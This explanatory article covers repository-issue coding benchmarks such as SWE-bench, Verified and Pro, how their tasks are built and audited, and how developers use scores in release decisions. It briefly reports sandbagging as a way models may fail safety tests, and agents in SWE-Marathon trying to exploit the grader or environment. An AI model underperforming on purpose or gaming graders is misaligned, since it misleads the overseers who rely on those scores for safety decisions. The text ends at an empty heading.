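# Software-engineering benchmarks in assessing frontier AI models and deciding on their release

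## What these benchmarks are and where they enter a release decision

A repository-issue benchmark tests how well an AI model can work on real software. The model gets a copy of an actual software project and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code accordingly. An automatic check then runs the changed project to see whether it works. The best-known family of these benchmarks began with SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023. Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since published their models' scores to show how well a new model writes code. They also consult the scores when deciding whether a model needs more safety review or stronger safeguards before release.

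### What the model has to do

A code repository contains all the files in a software project and a record of the changes made to them. Many projects keep theirs on GitHub, a website where anyone can read the public code and propose changes. An issue is a message on such a site that reports a bug or asks for a new feature. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers review it and, if they accept it, merge it into the project. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program on a known input and checks the result. Projects rerun their tests after each change to check that it hasn't broken something else.

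For example, an issue filed for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that its `kernS` function crashed when given the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request that fixed the bug also added a test that calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks that it returns the right answer. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents this as an example of a good task. To turn a fix like this into a benchmark task, the benchmark's makers give the model the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and the model has to write its own fix. It does not see the human solution, called the gold patch, or the tests that will grade its work.

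Grading follows the method in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The model submits a patch, a file that lists which lines of the project to change. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the model has dealt with the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The model resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test gets no credit. The patch need not resemble the human fix, since the tests check only what the code does. Developers quote the resolve rate, which is the share of tasks that the model resolves.

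Most of these tasks require a small change to a large codebase. In the original set, the average issue was 195 words long, the average project had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code (excluding tests), and the average human fix changed about 33 lines. Finding those lines is part of the task. In the first experiments, a simple search program chose the files each model would read, and the best performer, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had changed, the rate rose to 4.8%, and when they also trimmed those files to the code around the changed lines, it rose to 5.9%. Search therefore mattered, but this 2023 model still failed most tasks when given the right code. Later systems do their own searching. They run inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, prompts and a loop in which to act.

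SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, is a set of 500 of those tasks that human reviewers had checked. SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks, came out in September 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for Verified because of faulty tests and leaked answers, and recommended Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

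### Two uses of one score

These benchmarks are most familiar from public launch announcements, where readers use the scores to see whether a new model codes better than its predecessor or a rival's model. Verified became, in OpenAI's words, "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". For this purpose, the score mainly has to rank models correctly and show roughly how fast they are improving. OpenAI reported that the leading models' scores on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

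For safety decisions, developers use the same score to judge whether a model is still below a level of ability that calls for stronger precautions, regardless of how rival models score. OpenAI said it made SWE-bench Verified for this purpose. It wanted a sounder measure of whether its models could act on their own, and it had found that the original SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were. With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Some of that increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones. This is what one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

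An error in the score has different effects in advertising and in safety assessment. If faulty tests lower the score, the public figure undersells the product, which is a nuisance for the company, but the same error in a safety assessment could lead to a model being released with too few safeguards. If the score is too high because the model saw the answers during training, which researchers call contamination, the advertisement overstates the model's ability, while the safety assessment is at first only more cautious than it needs to be. Contamination eventually harms the safety assessment too, because a score that rises with exposure to the answers stops measuring ability, and the people who rely on it have to ignore it.

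Developers also have different incentives for the two kinds of test, and they often run both themselves. A high coding score helps sell a model, while a low score on a safety test can spare the developer the cost and delay of new safeguards.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Both companies wrote their own frameworks and revise them often. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

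The central idea in both is the capability threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, defines it as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that indicates that the risk under existing safeguards has grown meaningfully and that the developer needs to strengthen them. One threshold in that version is the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher without human help. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the corresponding "High" level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

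No one can write a unit test for that, so developers measure something easier and argue from the result. The most common form of this argument is the rule-out evaluation, a test on which a low score counts as evidence that the model is below the threshold. The reasoning is that any model that could do an entry-level researcher's job could also do these simpler tasks, so a model that cannot do them cannot do the job. Anthropic used one such test, a set of scaled-down research exercises, on the models it released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a score below 0.6 was low enough to rule out the researcher threshold, while a higher score would only have called for closer scrutiny. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers developers a framework template with the same logic, in which a model counts as below the general threshold only if it falls short on every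 benchmark in a list.

The argument holds only if the simpler tasks are necessary for the dangerous ability and the model failed them because it could not do them. On coding benchmarks, the second condition is the more likely to be false. A model can also fail because the test rejects a correct solution or because its scaffold is poor, and it might deliberately underperform, which OpenAI's framework lists as sandbagging.

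A high score does not prove that a model has reached a capability threshold, but it leaves the developer unable to rule that out. What happens next depends on the framework and on further evidence. OpenAI followed the same steps in 2026, using cybersecurity evaluations and expert assessment rather than repository-issue benchmarks. In August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, in a model called Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold and that stronger safeguards were necessary.

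Outsiders learn about most of this from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and, often, the reasons for the release decision. OpenAI commits in its framework to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area and its reasoning about deployment, though it reserves the right to shorten or redact them. Anthropic's May 2025 card runs to more than 120 pages, but the conclusions that matter for release can be brief. In its summary of the later card for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had deployed the model with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

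### Why coding ability is a safety matter

Repairing an algebra library harms nobody. Developers watch coding ability because they take it as an early sign of two other abilities.

These benchmarks partly test whether a model can work without supervision. To resolve an issue, it has to read unfamiliar material, decide what is wrong and fix it correctly, with no person steering each step. In 2024 OpenAI made a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own "a key component" of the Medium risk level for what it then called Model Autonomy. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to several more worrying abilities, including autonomous replication, in which a model copies and sustains itself without human help.

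The other is AI research itself, since much of the work of improving AI systems consists of writing and running code. A model that could do this work well might speed up the development of its successors. The Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a model that brings about a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI warns that new capabilities and new risks, including risks to human control of the system, could then appear faster than the company's oversight could find and handle them. In September 2026, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely.

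A 33-line repair is a much smaller task than a research programme. OpenAI acknowledged this gap when it launched Verified, warning that SWE-bench covers only a narrow part of what it meant by autonomy and needs other tests beside it. The gap matters little to a rule-out argument while models do badly, since a model that cannot make small repairs is unlikely to be running a laboratory. But once models do well, their success on small repairs leaves open how much more they can do. By February 2026 Anthropic was facing a version of this difficulty. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

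### From a task to a decision

Using a software-engineering benchmark in a release decision involves six steps: task, grade, score, claim about ability, comparison with a threshold, and decision. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 went through all six. The tasks were 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified that people had estimated would take an engineer more than an hour. Anthropic graded the solutions with unit tests, and the model solved an average of 16.6 problems over ten runs. From this, Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet reliably do most of the work that takes one of its entry-level engineers two to eight hours. It had set the threshold at half of the problems, and the model fell short of it.

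Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it was considering, because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The coding result was only one part of the evidence behind the decision.

Each step depends on the one before it. If a test requires a detail that the issue never mentioned, a correct solution fails every time, and averaging over ten runs will not correct the grade. An accurate score may still support only a modest claim, because problems that take "more than an hour" are used here as a proxy for work that takes up to eight hours. And a sound claim is of little use if the threshold is set at the wrong level or the decision-makers give the result too much or too little weight. At Anthropic, the decision-makers were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling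 Officer, who was in charge of the policy. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, automated tests have preset performance levels that suggest when a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with everything else it knows, including how reliable the tests are, and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

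## Turning merged code changes into test tasks

Jimenez and colleagues extracted the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench from the history of real projects, where someone had already reported a problem, fixed it and added a test for the fix. A program can do most of the sorting, so building a large benchmark takes little manual work. But the original contributors weren't writing exam questions, so each task is only as clear and fair as what they happened to write.

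### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started with the 100 most downloaded packages in August 2023 on PyPI, the public index of Python libraries. They found each package's repository on GitHub and checked that its licence allowed free use. They wanted popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests. The benchmark draws on 12 such projects, from which they collected 93,139 pull requests.

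A pull request became a candidate only if it met three conditions. First, the maintainers had merged it. Second, it resolved an issue, which a script checked by searching its title, description and commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change) for phrases such as "fixes #24". Third, it changed at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the fix. About one pull request in eight met all three, which left 11,407 candidates.

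A script then split each candidate into the parts of a task. The task description is the text of the linked issue, plus any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. Jimenez and colleagues left out later comments because they might give away the solution. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and all the other changes became the gold patch.

The last filter was to run the code, which requires the right version of Python and of every library that the project depends on. Setting this up separately for each task would have taken too much manual work, while one setup for a whole project usually failed on its older code. The researchers compromised on one setup for each release version of a project, and worked out each one by hand from the project's documentation. A program then took every candidate through the same steps:

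1. Restore the project to its state before the fix and install it.
2. Add the tests from the pull request, run them, and record which pass and which fail.
3. Apply the gold patch.
4. Run the same tests again and record the results.

If any step failed, the researchers dropped the candidate, which generally removed about half of them. They then compared the two sets of results and kept only candidates with at least one test that went from failing to passing, since otherwise the tests couldn't show that a model had resolved the issue. They also dropped candidates whose first run produced the errors Python gives when a name doesn't exist. Such an error suggests that the test calls a function the fix introduced, and a developer couldn't guess that function's name from the issue. One candidate in five remained, or about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

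| Project | Pull requests collected | Merged, with an issue and tests | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Sphinx | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| pytest | 5,147 | 750 | 119 |
| xarray | 3,416 | 812 | 110 |
| Astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
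| Requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
| seaborn | 1,004 | 203 | 22 |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| **Total** | **93,139** | **11,407** | **2,294** |

The filters left the tasks unevenly spread across projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 37% of the tasks, while Flask, another web framework, supplies less than 1%. A model that is unusually good at Django will therefore do well on the benchmark as a whole.

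The two test runs also provide the marking key by showing which tests are fail-to-pass and which are pass-to-pass. The grading program ignores tests that fail even with the gold patch applied. It tries to repair malformed patch files, and a patch that it still can't apply scores zero. Early models had trouble formatting patches. In one of the first experiments, 302 of the 988 Claude 2 patches that the program applied had needed repair.

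The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check whether the model has broken something, and only one fail-to-pass test, which checks whether it has solved the problem.

### A two-line repair in Django

The task called django__django-11099 shows the procedure at its best. The name refers to pull request 11099 in the Django project. The problem came from Robert Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a ticket on Django's own issue tracker. Django checks each new username against a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text:

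`^[\w.@+-]+$`

This pattern is meant to allow only letters, digits, underscores and the symbols `.`, `@`, `+` and `-` from the start of the name (`^`) to the end (`$`). But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. In a ticket labelled "easy pickings", Grosse explained this and suggested using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only the true start and end.

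Django has one username validator for plain English letters and another for letters from any alphabet, and both contained the faulty pattern. In the source code that Django now publishes, both patterns read:

`^[\w.@+-]+\Z`

The fix thus comes down to one changed line in each validator. It leaves `^` alone, because `^` causes no trouble here.

The old and new patterns give different answers only for a name that ends in a line break, so a fail-to-pass test for this task has to try such a name and expect Django to reject it. The test fails on the old code, which accepts the name, and passes with the gold patch, which rejects it. A model could also pass by using Grosse's version with `\A`, which behaves identically. If a model made the validators reject every name, it would pass this test but fail any test that expects Django to accept an ordinary name. If it removed the line break and accepted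 the rest, it would also fail, which is fair because the ticket asks for rejection.

The ticket describes the wrong behaviour, its cause and the behaviour that Django should have. This makes the task fair but also very easy, since the only work left is to find the two lines. Small repairs like this are common even in SWE-bench Verified, the set that human reviewers checked. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in that set need a change of only one or two lines.

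### Text and tests written for colleagues

Many issues give much less detail than Grosse's. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, OpenAI traced the faults it found to the source of the tasks. People write issues and pull requests to work together, often through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and the resulting description, code and tests don't always fit together as a self-contained problem. A contributor writes a test to check one particular change, and colleagues who can see that change don't need the test to allow for every other solution.

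The SWE-bench procedure can make this worse. The task description leaves out anything written after the pull request's first commit, but the tests come from the version that the maintainers finally merged. If a reviewer asks for a differently worded error message in between, and the contributor updates the test to match, the model has to meet a requirement that isn't in the description. Including the review conversation would fix this but might also reveal the solution.

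Running the tests before and after the gold patch does not catch such cases, because a test that requires one exact wording fails on the old code and passes on the new code, just as a good test does. The procedure shows that the gold patch passes, but not whether a different correct solution would. The check for missing names removes one common kind of unfair test, but it can miss tests that require a specific error message, option or file location.

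Tests can be too lenient for a related reason. In a real project the maintainers read a proposed change before they merge it, so the tests don't have to catch every mistake. On the benchmark nobody reads the model's patch, and an incomplete fix can pass.

Sometimes part of the description is missing for a model that handles only text. Jimenez and colleagues found embedded images in 32% of the tasks from Matplotlib, a charting library. The model gets a link instead of the faulty chart that a person reading the issue would see.

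### Adding the missing instructions

Deng and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built SWE-Bench Pro to have larger tasks and fuller descriptions. They started from pairs of consecutive commits, in which the newer commit solved a problem in the older code. They could use changes that had no good issue attached, because people would write the task descriptions anyway. They left out trivial edits of up to ten lines. The average gold patch in Pro changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files in the original benchmark. They also capped each project at 100 tasks so that no project dominates, as Django does in SWE-bench.

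Each description in Pro has up to three parts. The problem statement resembles an ordinary issue, rewritten from whatever material the contributors left. A list of requirements then specifies details that the tests check, and where necessary an interface section names the functions and classes that the tests will call. One task asks for a new feature in Open Library, an online book catalogue. When Amazon has no data on a book, the software should look it up in Google Books. The requirements add two details that no one could have guessed from the problem statement. A function called `stage_from_google_books` must do the lookup, and the lookup should happen only if two particular settings are present in the request.

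This added text has a large effect on scores. With caps on each model's steps and spending, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 22.7% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the model has to choose its own names and interfaces. This is surely part of the cause, but the requirements also make decisions that an engineer would otherwise have to make, such as when to fall back on another source. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from fairer grading and how much from an easier task. Deng and colleagues accept that the full version tests whether a model can carry out a detailed specification, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous request.

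Pro is also distinctive in taking its public and held-out tasks only from projects under the GPL and similar "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms. This is meant to give AI companies a legal reason to keep the code out of their training data, but it is only a deterrent, since the code is still on the open web. The rule also narrows the choice of software. Of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, only Pylint has a GPL licence, so the rule would have excluded Django.

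Deng and colleagues published 731 of Pro's 1,865 tasks and kept the others private. The 858 held-out tasks come from a separate group of open-source projects, and the researchers plan to use them later to check whether models have overfitted to the public tasks. The remaining 276 are commercial tasks, drawn from code that Scale AI bought from startups and cannot legally release. Keeping tasks private protects the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults, and OpenAI's audit covered only the public set. The best model in the first experiments resolved only 17.8% of the commercial tasks, and readers cannot tell how much of this is due to harder code and how much to faulty tasks.

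This took a lot of human work. Scale AI used people to write the descriptions, software engineers to build the environment for each project, and reviewers to remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

### Automating the setup

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes getting old code to run as the most laborious part of building these benchmarks. It cites SWE-Gym, an earlier collection whose makers spent more than 200 hours on this step. For Multi-SWE-bench, which covers seven programming languages, 68 expert annotators took about a year to produce 1,632 tasks.

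Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft automated the setup with an AI agent called RepoLaunch. It reads the project's installation notes, chooses a suitable base system and installs the software inside a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Then it runs the project's tests, reads the errors and tries again. A second agent checks the result. The installer can use only library versions that existed on the date of the old code, because newer ones might not work with it. This process gives every task its own environment, which Jimenez and colleagues had found too laborious to do by hand.

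To build the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues started with 8,577 popular Python repositories, narrowed them to 3,316 by activity and share of Python code, and kept the 2,609 with a valid open-source licence. The first release contains 1,319 tasks from 93 of these repositories, all based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. The team planned to add new tasks every month so that models would face problems that appeared after their training.

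The automated pipeline reruns the tests several times and discards tasks with inconsistent results, but no person checks whether the issue gives enough information to solve the problem. The pipeline also favours projects that an agent can install. The average project in SWE-bench-Live has 85,000 lines of Python, far fewer than the codebases in the original benchmark. If the tasks change every month, models tested in different months are given different tasks, which makes their scores harder to compare.

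*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) took automation much further. The team, at the company Nebius, started with about 580,000 candidate tasks from 21,000 repositories and ended with 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages. To reach this scale, they had an agent work out the setup once for each repository, on the most recent task, and reused it for all the older ones. Jimenez and colleagues had rejected this shortcut because it typically doesn't suit older code, but the Nebius team had so many candidates that they could drop the tasks that wouldn't run and still have many left. The remaining tasks are presumably the ones whose requirements had changed least.

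SWE-rebench V2 uses three language models instead of human reviewers to check the issue descriptions, and keeps a task only if all three rate the issue clear enough to act on. It also runs the project's entire test suite, while the original SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. Running the full suite is more likely to detect when a change breaks something elsewhere in the program.

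Badertdinov and colleagues intended these tasks mainly for training, in which a model can attempt them repeatedly with the test results as its reward. They also released more than 120,000 further training tasks from pull requests that had no linked issue. A language model given the finished patch wrote each of these task descriptions, and the team had to add a filter for descriptions that gave away the solution. Models can now be trained on tens of thousands of problems in the same format as the benchmark, so a rising score may partly reflect familiarity with that format.

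Covering more programming languages creates new problems. C and C++ programs must be compiled, or translated into machine code, before they can run. If the grader applies a patch without recompiling, it tests the old program. Test tools also report their results in different formats, and the Nebius team had a language model write the code to read them. Smaller multilingual sets avoid some of these problems through manual selection. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for scientific work, describes SWE-bench Multilingual as 300 hand-picked tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages. That is about 33 tasks per language, too few to show much about a model's ability in any one language.

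### Tasks written from scratch

All these sets still start from code changes that people made for other purposes. OpenAI concluded from its audit that experienced developers should write new benchmarks specifically to test models. DeepSWE, from the training-data company Datacurve, takes this approach, with 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five languages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, notes that the authors write each task from scratch and never submit the solution to the project, so there is no public pull request that a model could have seen.

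Datacurve finds its task writers through a platform where programmers set challenges and compete for bounties, according to *DeepSWE*, a conference talk by one of the company's engineers (Shi, 2026). Many of these writers maintain or regularly contribute to the projects they write tasks for, so they know what a realistic request looks like and whether the maintainers might accept the result.

Their instructions are short, at about 2,160 characters compared with more than 4,500 in Pro, but the reference solutions average 668 lines. Datacurve wanted each request to read like one engineer's request to another, leaving the model to work out which functions to write, so the tests have to accept many possible designs. If the task is to run both immediate and delayed operations, for example, the tests should check that each kind finishes correctly, whatever the internal functions are called. A person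 who writes the request and the tests together can make sure they match, which is hard to do afterwards with a test that someone else wrote for a different purpose.

Writing tasks this way is slow, and with only 113 tasks, each one counts for almost a percentage point of the score. Shi acknowledged that the emphasis on long tasks leaves too little bug-finding and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Engineers spend a good deal of their time on both. Some prompts still hint at a method. No maintainer asked for these changes, so their realism depends on the judgement of authors Datacurve chose. Datacurve sells training data for coding models, so it has a commercial interest in which tests the industry adopts.

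The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) are even less like single pull requests. There are only 20, and an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its makers checked the tests for shortcuts that would let a model pass without doing the work, but they still observed agents trying to exploit the grader or the environment in 13.8% of attempts.

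## Screening tasks for faulty tests and descriptions

Running the gold patch cannot show whether a task is fair, so someone has to read the description, the tests and the gold patch together and judge what an engineer could have known from the description alone. OpenAI has done three large reviews of this kind since 2024, and outside researchers have done smaller ones. Their counts of faulty tasks differ, partly because the reviewers looked for different faults.

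In its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. An overly strict test rejects working solutions because it checks for details that the description never gave. An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce. These two faults are often the same mismatch, and either relaxing the test or adding a sentence to the description could fix it. A misleading prompt points the model towards the wrong behaviour. All three make a model look worse than it is. A low-coverage test makes a model look better than it is, because it checks so little that incomplete work passes.

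### The campaign behind SWE-bench Verified

One of the unfair tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench in 2024 came from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user had noticed that a function accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the option. The hidden test therefore checks that using `copy` produces an exactly worded warning that the option is unused, has been deprecated (marked for removal) since version 0.22, and will be removed in version 0.24. A model would fail the test if it took the obvious approach of making `copy` work, and it never sees the discussion in which the maintainers chose the warning's wording.

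To remove tasks like this, OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks with particular care and used them as an entrance test for the reviewers. The reviewers had time to study the code and did not have to know the projects beforehand.

Each reviewer judged whether a task's issue left out so much that it would be unfair to test a model on it, and whether the fail-to-pass tests rejected valid solutions. They rated each problem from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 meant it was minor at most, and 2 and 3 meant it was serious enough to discard the task. They also estimated how long the task would take a developer, and could report any other major fault in their own words.

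Three people labelled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels for each question. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified description and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems, so at least 31% must have had both faults. About 540 tasks remained. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random.

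OpenAI admitted that the rule was probably too strict. If each reviewer wrongly rejected one sound task in ten, and a single rejection was enough to remove a task, three independent reviewers would remove 27% of the sound tasks. That loss is acceptable if enough tasks remain, but the screening removed a larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones. Reviewers estimated that about 380 of the 1,699 tasks would take more than an hour, and only 45 of those are in Verified. So about one in eight long tasks survived, compared with more than one in three shorter ones. Long tasks have more to specify, so an issue can leave out more. The screening made the benchmark fairer but left very few of the tasks that would reveal most about long, unsupervised work.

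The questions covered whether the tests rejected correct solutions, but not whether they accepted incorrect ones. A reviewer who noticed that a test was easy to fool could only mention it under other faults.

Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, who led the SWE-bench paper, co-wrote the Verified announcement, so the benchmark's makers helped to correct it. OpenAI released the reviewers' labels for all the screened tasks, which lets outsiders check them or apply a different cut-off.

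### What the reviewers missed

Over the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

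The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%. OpenAI called these "narrow" and "wide" tests, respectively, at the time. Another 5.1% had other kinds of faults. According to OpenAI, all 82 tasks were extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

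The task pylint-4551 shows how easy it is to miss such a fault. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. Given the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string. The request is clear enough, and a programmer could implement it in many ways.

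The contributor who fixed it put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file loads that function by name:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

If a model names its function anything else, or writes the same logic without a separate function, Python stops at this line with an error. None of the tests in the file run, so the model fails however good its diagrams are. Both the automatic filters used to build SWE-bench and the three reviewers in 2024 let this task through.

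The description in sympy-18199 covers only part of the required work. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), which means finding every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue describes a bug where the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. With n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17, for example, both sides leave remainder 0 when x = 0. A model can fix this by adding a check for that case.

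The original pull request closed three issues about `nthroot_mod`. The task description contains only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three. The contributor had also made the function work when the modulus p is not prime, which takes more than an extra check. For example, x² = 1 (mod 15) has four solutions, and the usual method is to solve the equation modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combine the answers. OpenAI often saw models make the requested repair correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

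The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because o3 had trouble with them. Tests that reject correct work make good models fail, so they will be unusually common in a sample of failures. Across the whole benchmark, the audit found that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. Models do solve some of these 82, which OpenAI took as evidence that the models had seen the answers in training. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the 80.9% that the best model had reached, and that limit would explain much of the slowdown.

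OpenAI's minimum is well above an earlier outside estimate. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on how it runs the benchmark, gives its previous estimate that 5–10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, contain errors. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, some because their tests need internet access and others because they need incompatible software versions. Unlike errors in the tasks themselves, these problems can be fixed by changing the setup. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

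### Tests that accept wrong work

OpenAI also did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, which limited the faults it could find. The tests for those tasks can be passed, but they may be too easy, and an audit of failures will rarely reveal that. Other researchers examined the solutions that had passed.

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined 251 patches that GPT-4 had produced for the original SWE-bench with the SWE-agent scaffold and that had passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch, then settled their disagreements. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. They attributed these 78 passes, 31% of the total, to weak tests.

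In one of the incomplete patches, the model changed a safety check in Django that should raise an error if certain code runs inside an event loop, the part of a program that switches between waiting jobs. The gold patch handles the case where there is no event loop and checks that the loop is running before it raises the error. The model's patch does neither, but it passed the tests.

Aleithan and colleagues found a further 82 patches (33%) for tasks whose issue or comments already gave the solution. This makes the task too easy, but a copied solution still works, so passing it is not a grading error. The often-quoted fall in GPT-4's score from 12.47% to 3.97% combines both problems. The higher score also counts all 286 tasks listed as solved in the leaderboard files, although the logs confirmed only 251. After the review, 91 of those remained, or 3.97% of the benchmark. The paper also gives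 a corrected score of 5.49%, which seems to come from subtracting the suspicious patches from 286.

Judging a patch by its resemblance to the gold patch can also lead to errors. For a Django task about reversing an ordered set, the researchers classed the model's patch as incorrect because it reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reversed the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python returns only its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, should do the same thing.

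The 2024 screening had only a limited effect on weak tests. Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of the same system's 112 passing patches on Verified (22%) to be incorrect or incomplete. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three other systems on Verified that found an average of 7.8% of passing patches to be incorrect.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem by writing better tests. Their program first adds tests for code that is relevant to the fix but that the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that catch them. The program strengthened the tests for half of the 500 Verified tasks. When the researchers regraded patches from the top 30 systems, the new tests rejected about one in five of those that had originally passed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth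 place. The weak tests had evidently helped some systems more than others, so they distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

Tests added to fix low coverage can be too strict, though. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of ways to judge patches, reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch. The team revised or removed those tests before it counted 2,184 rejections among 11,041 patches, and it checked 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The one-in-five figure therefore depends on how well that repair worked, and is probably better treated as a sign that weak tests are common on Verified than as a precise rate.

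### Auditing SWE-Bench Pro

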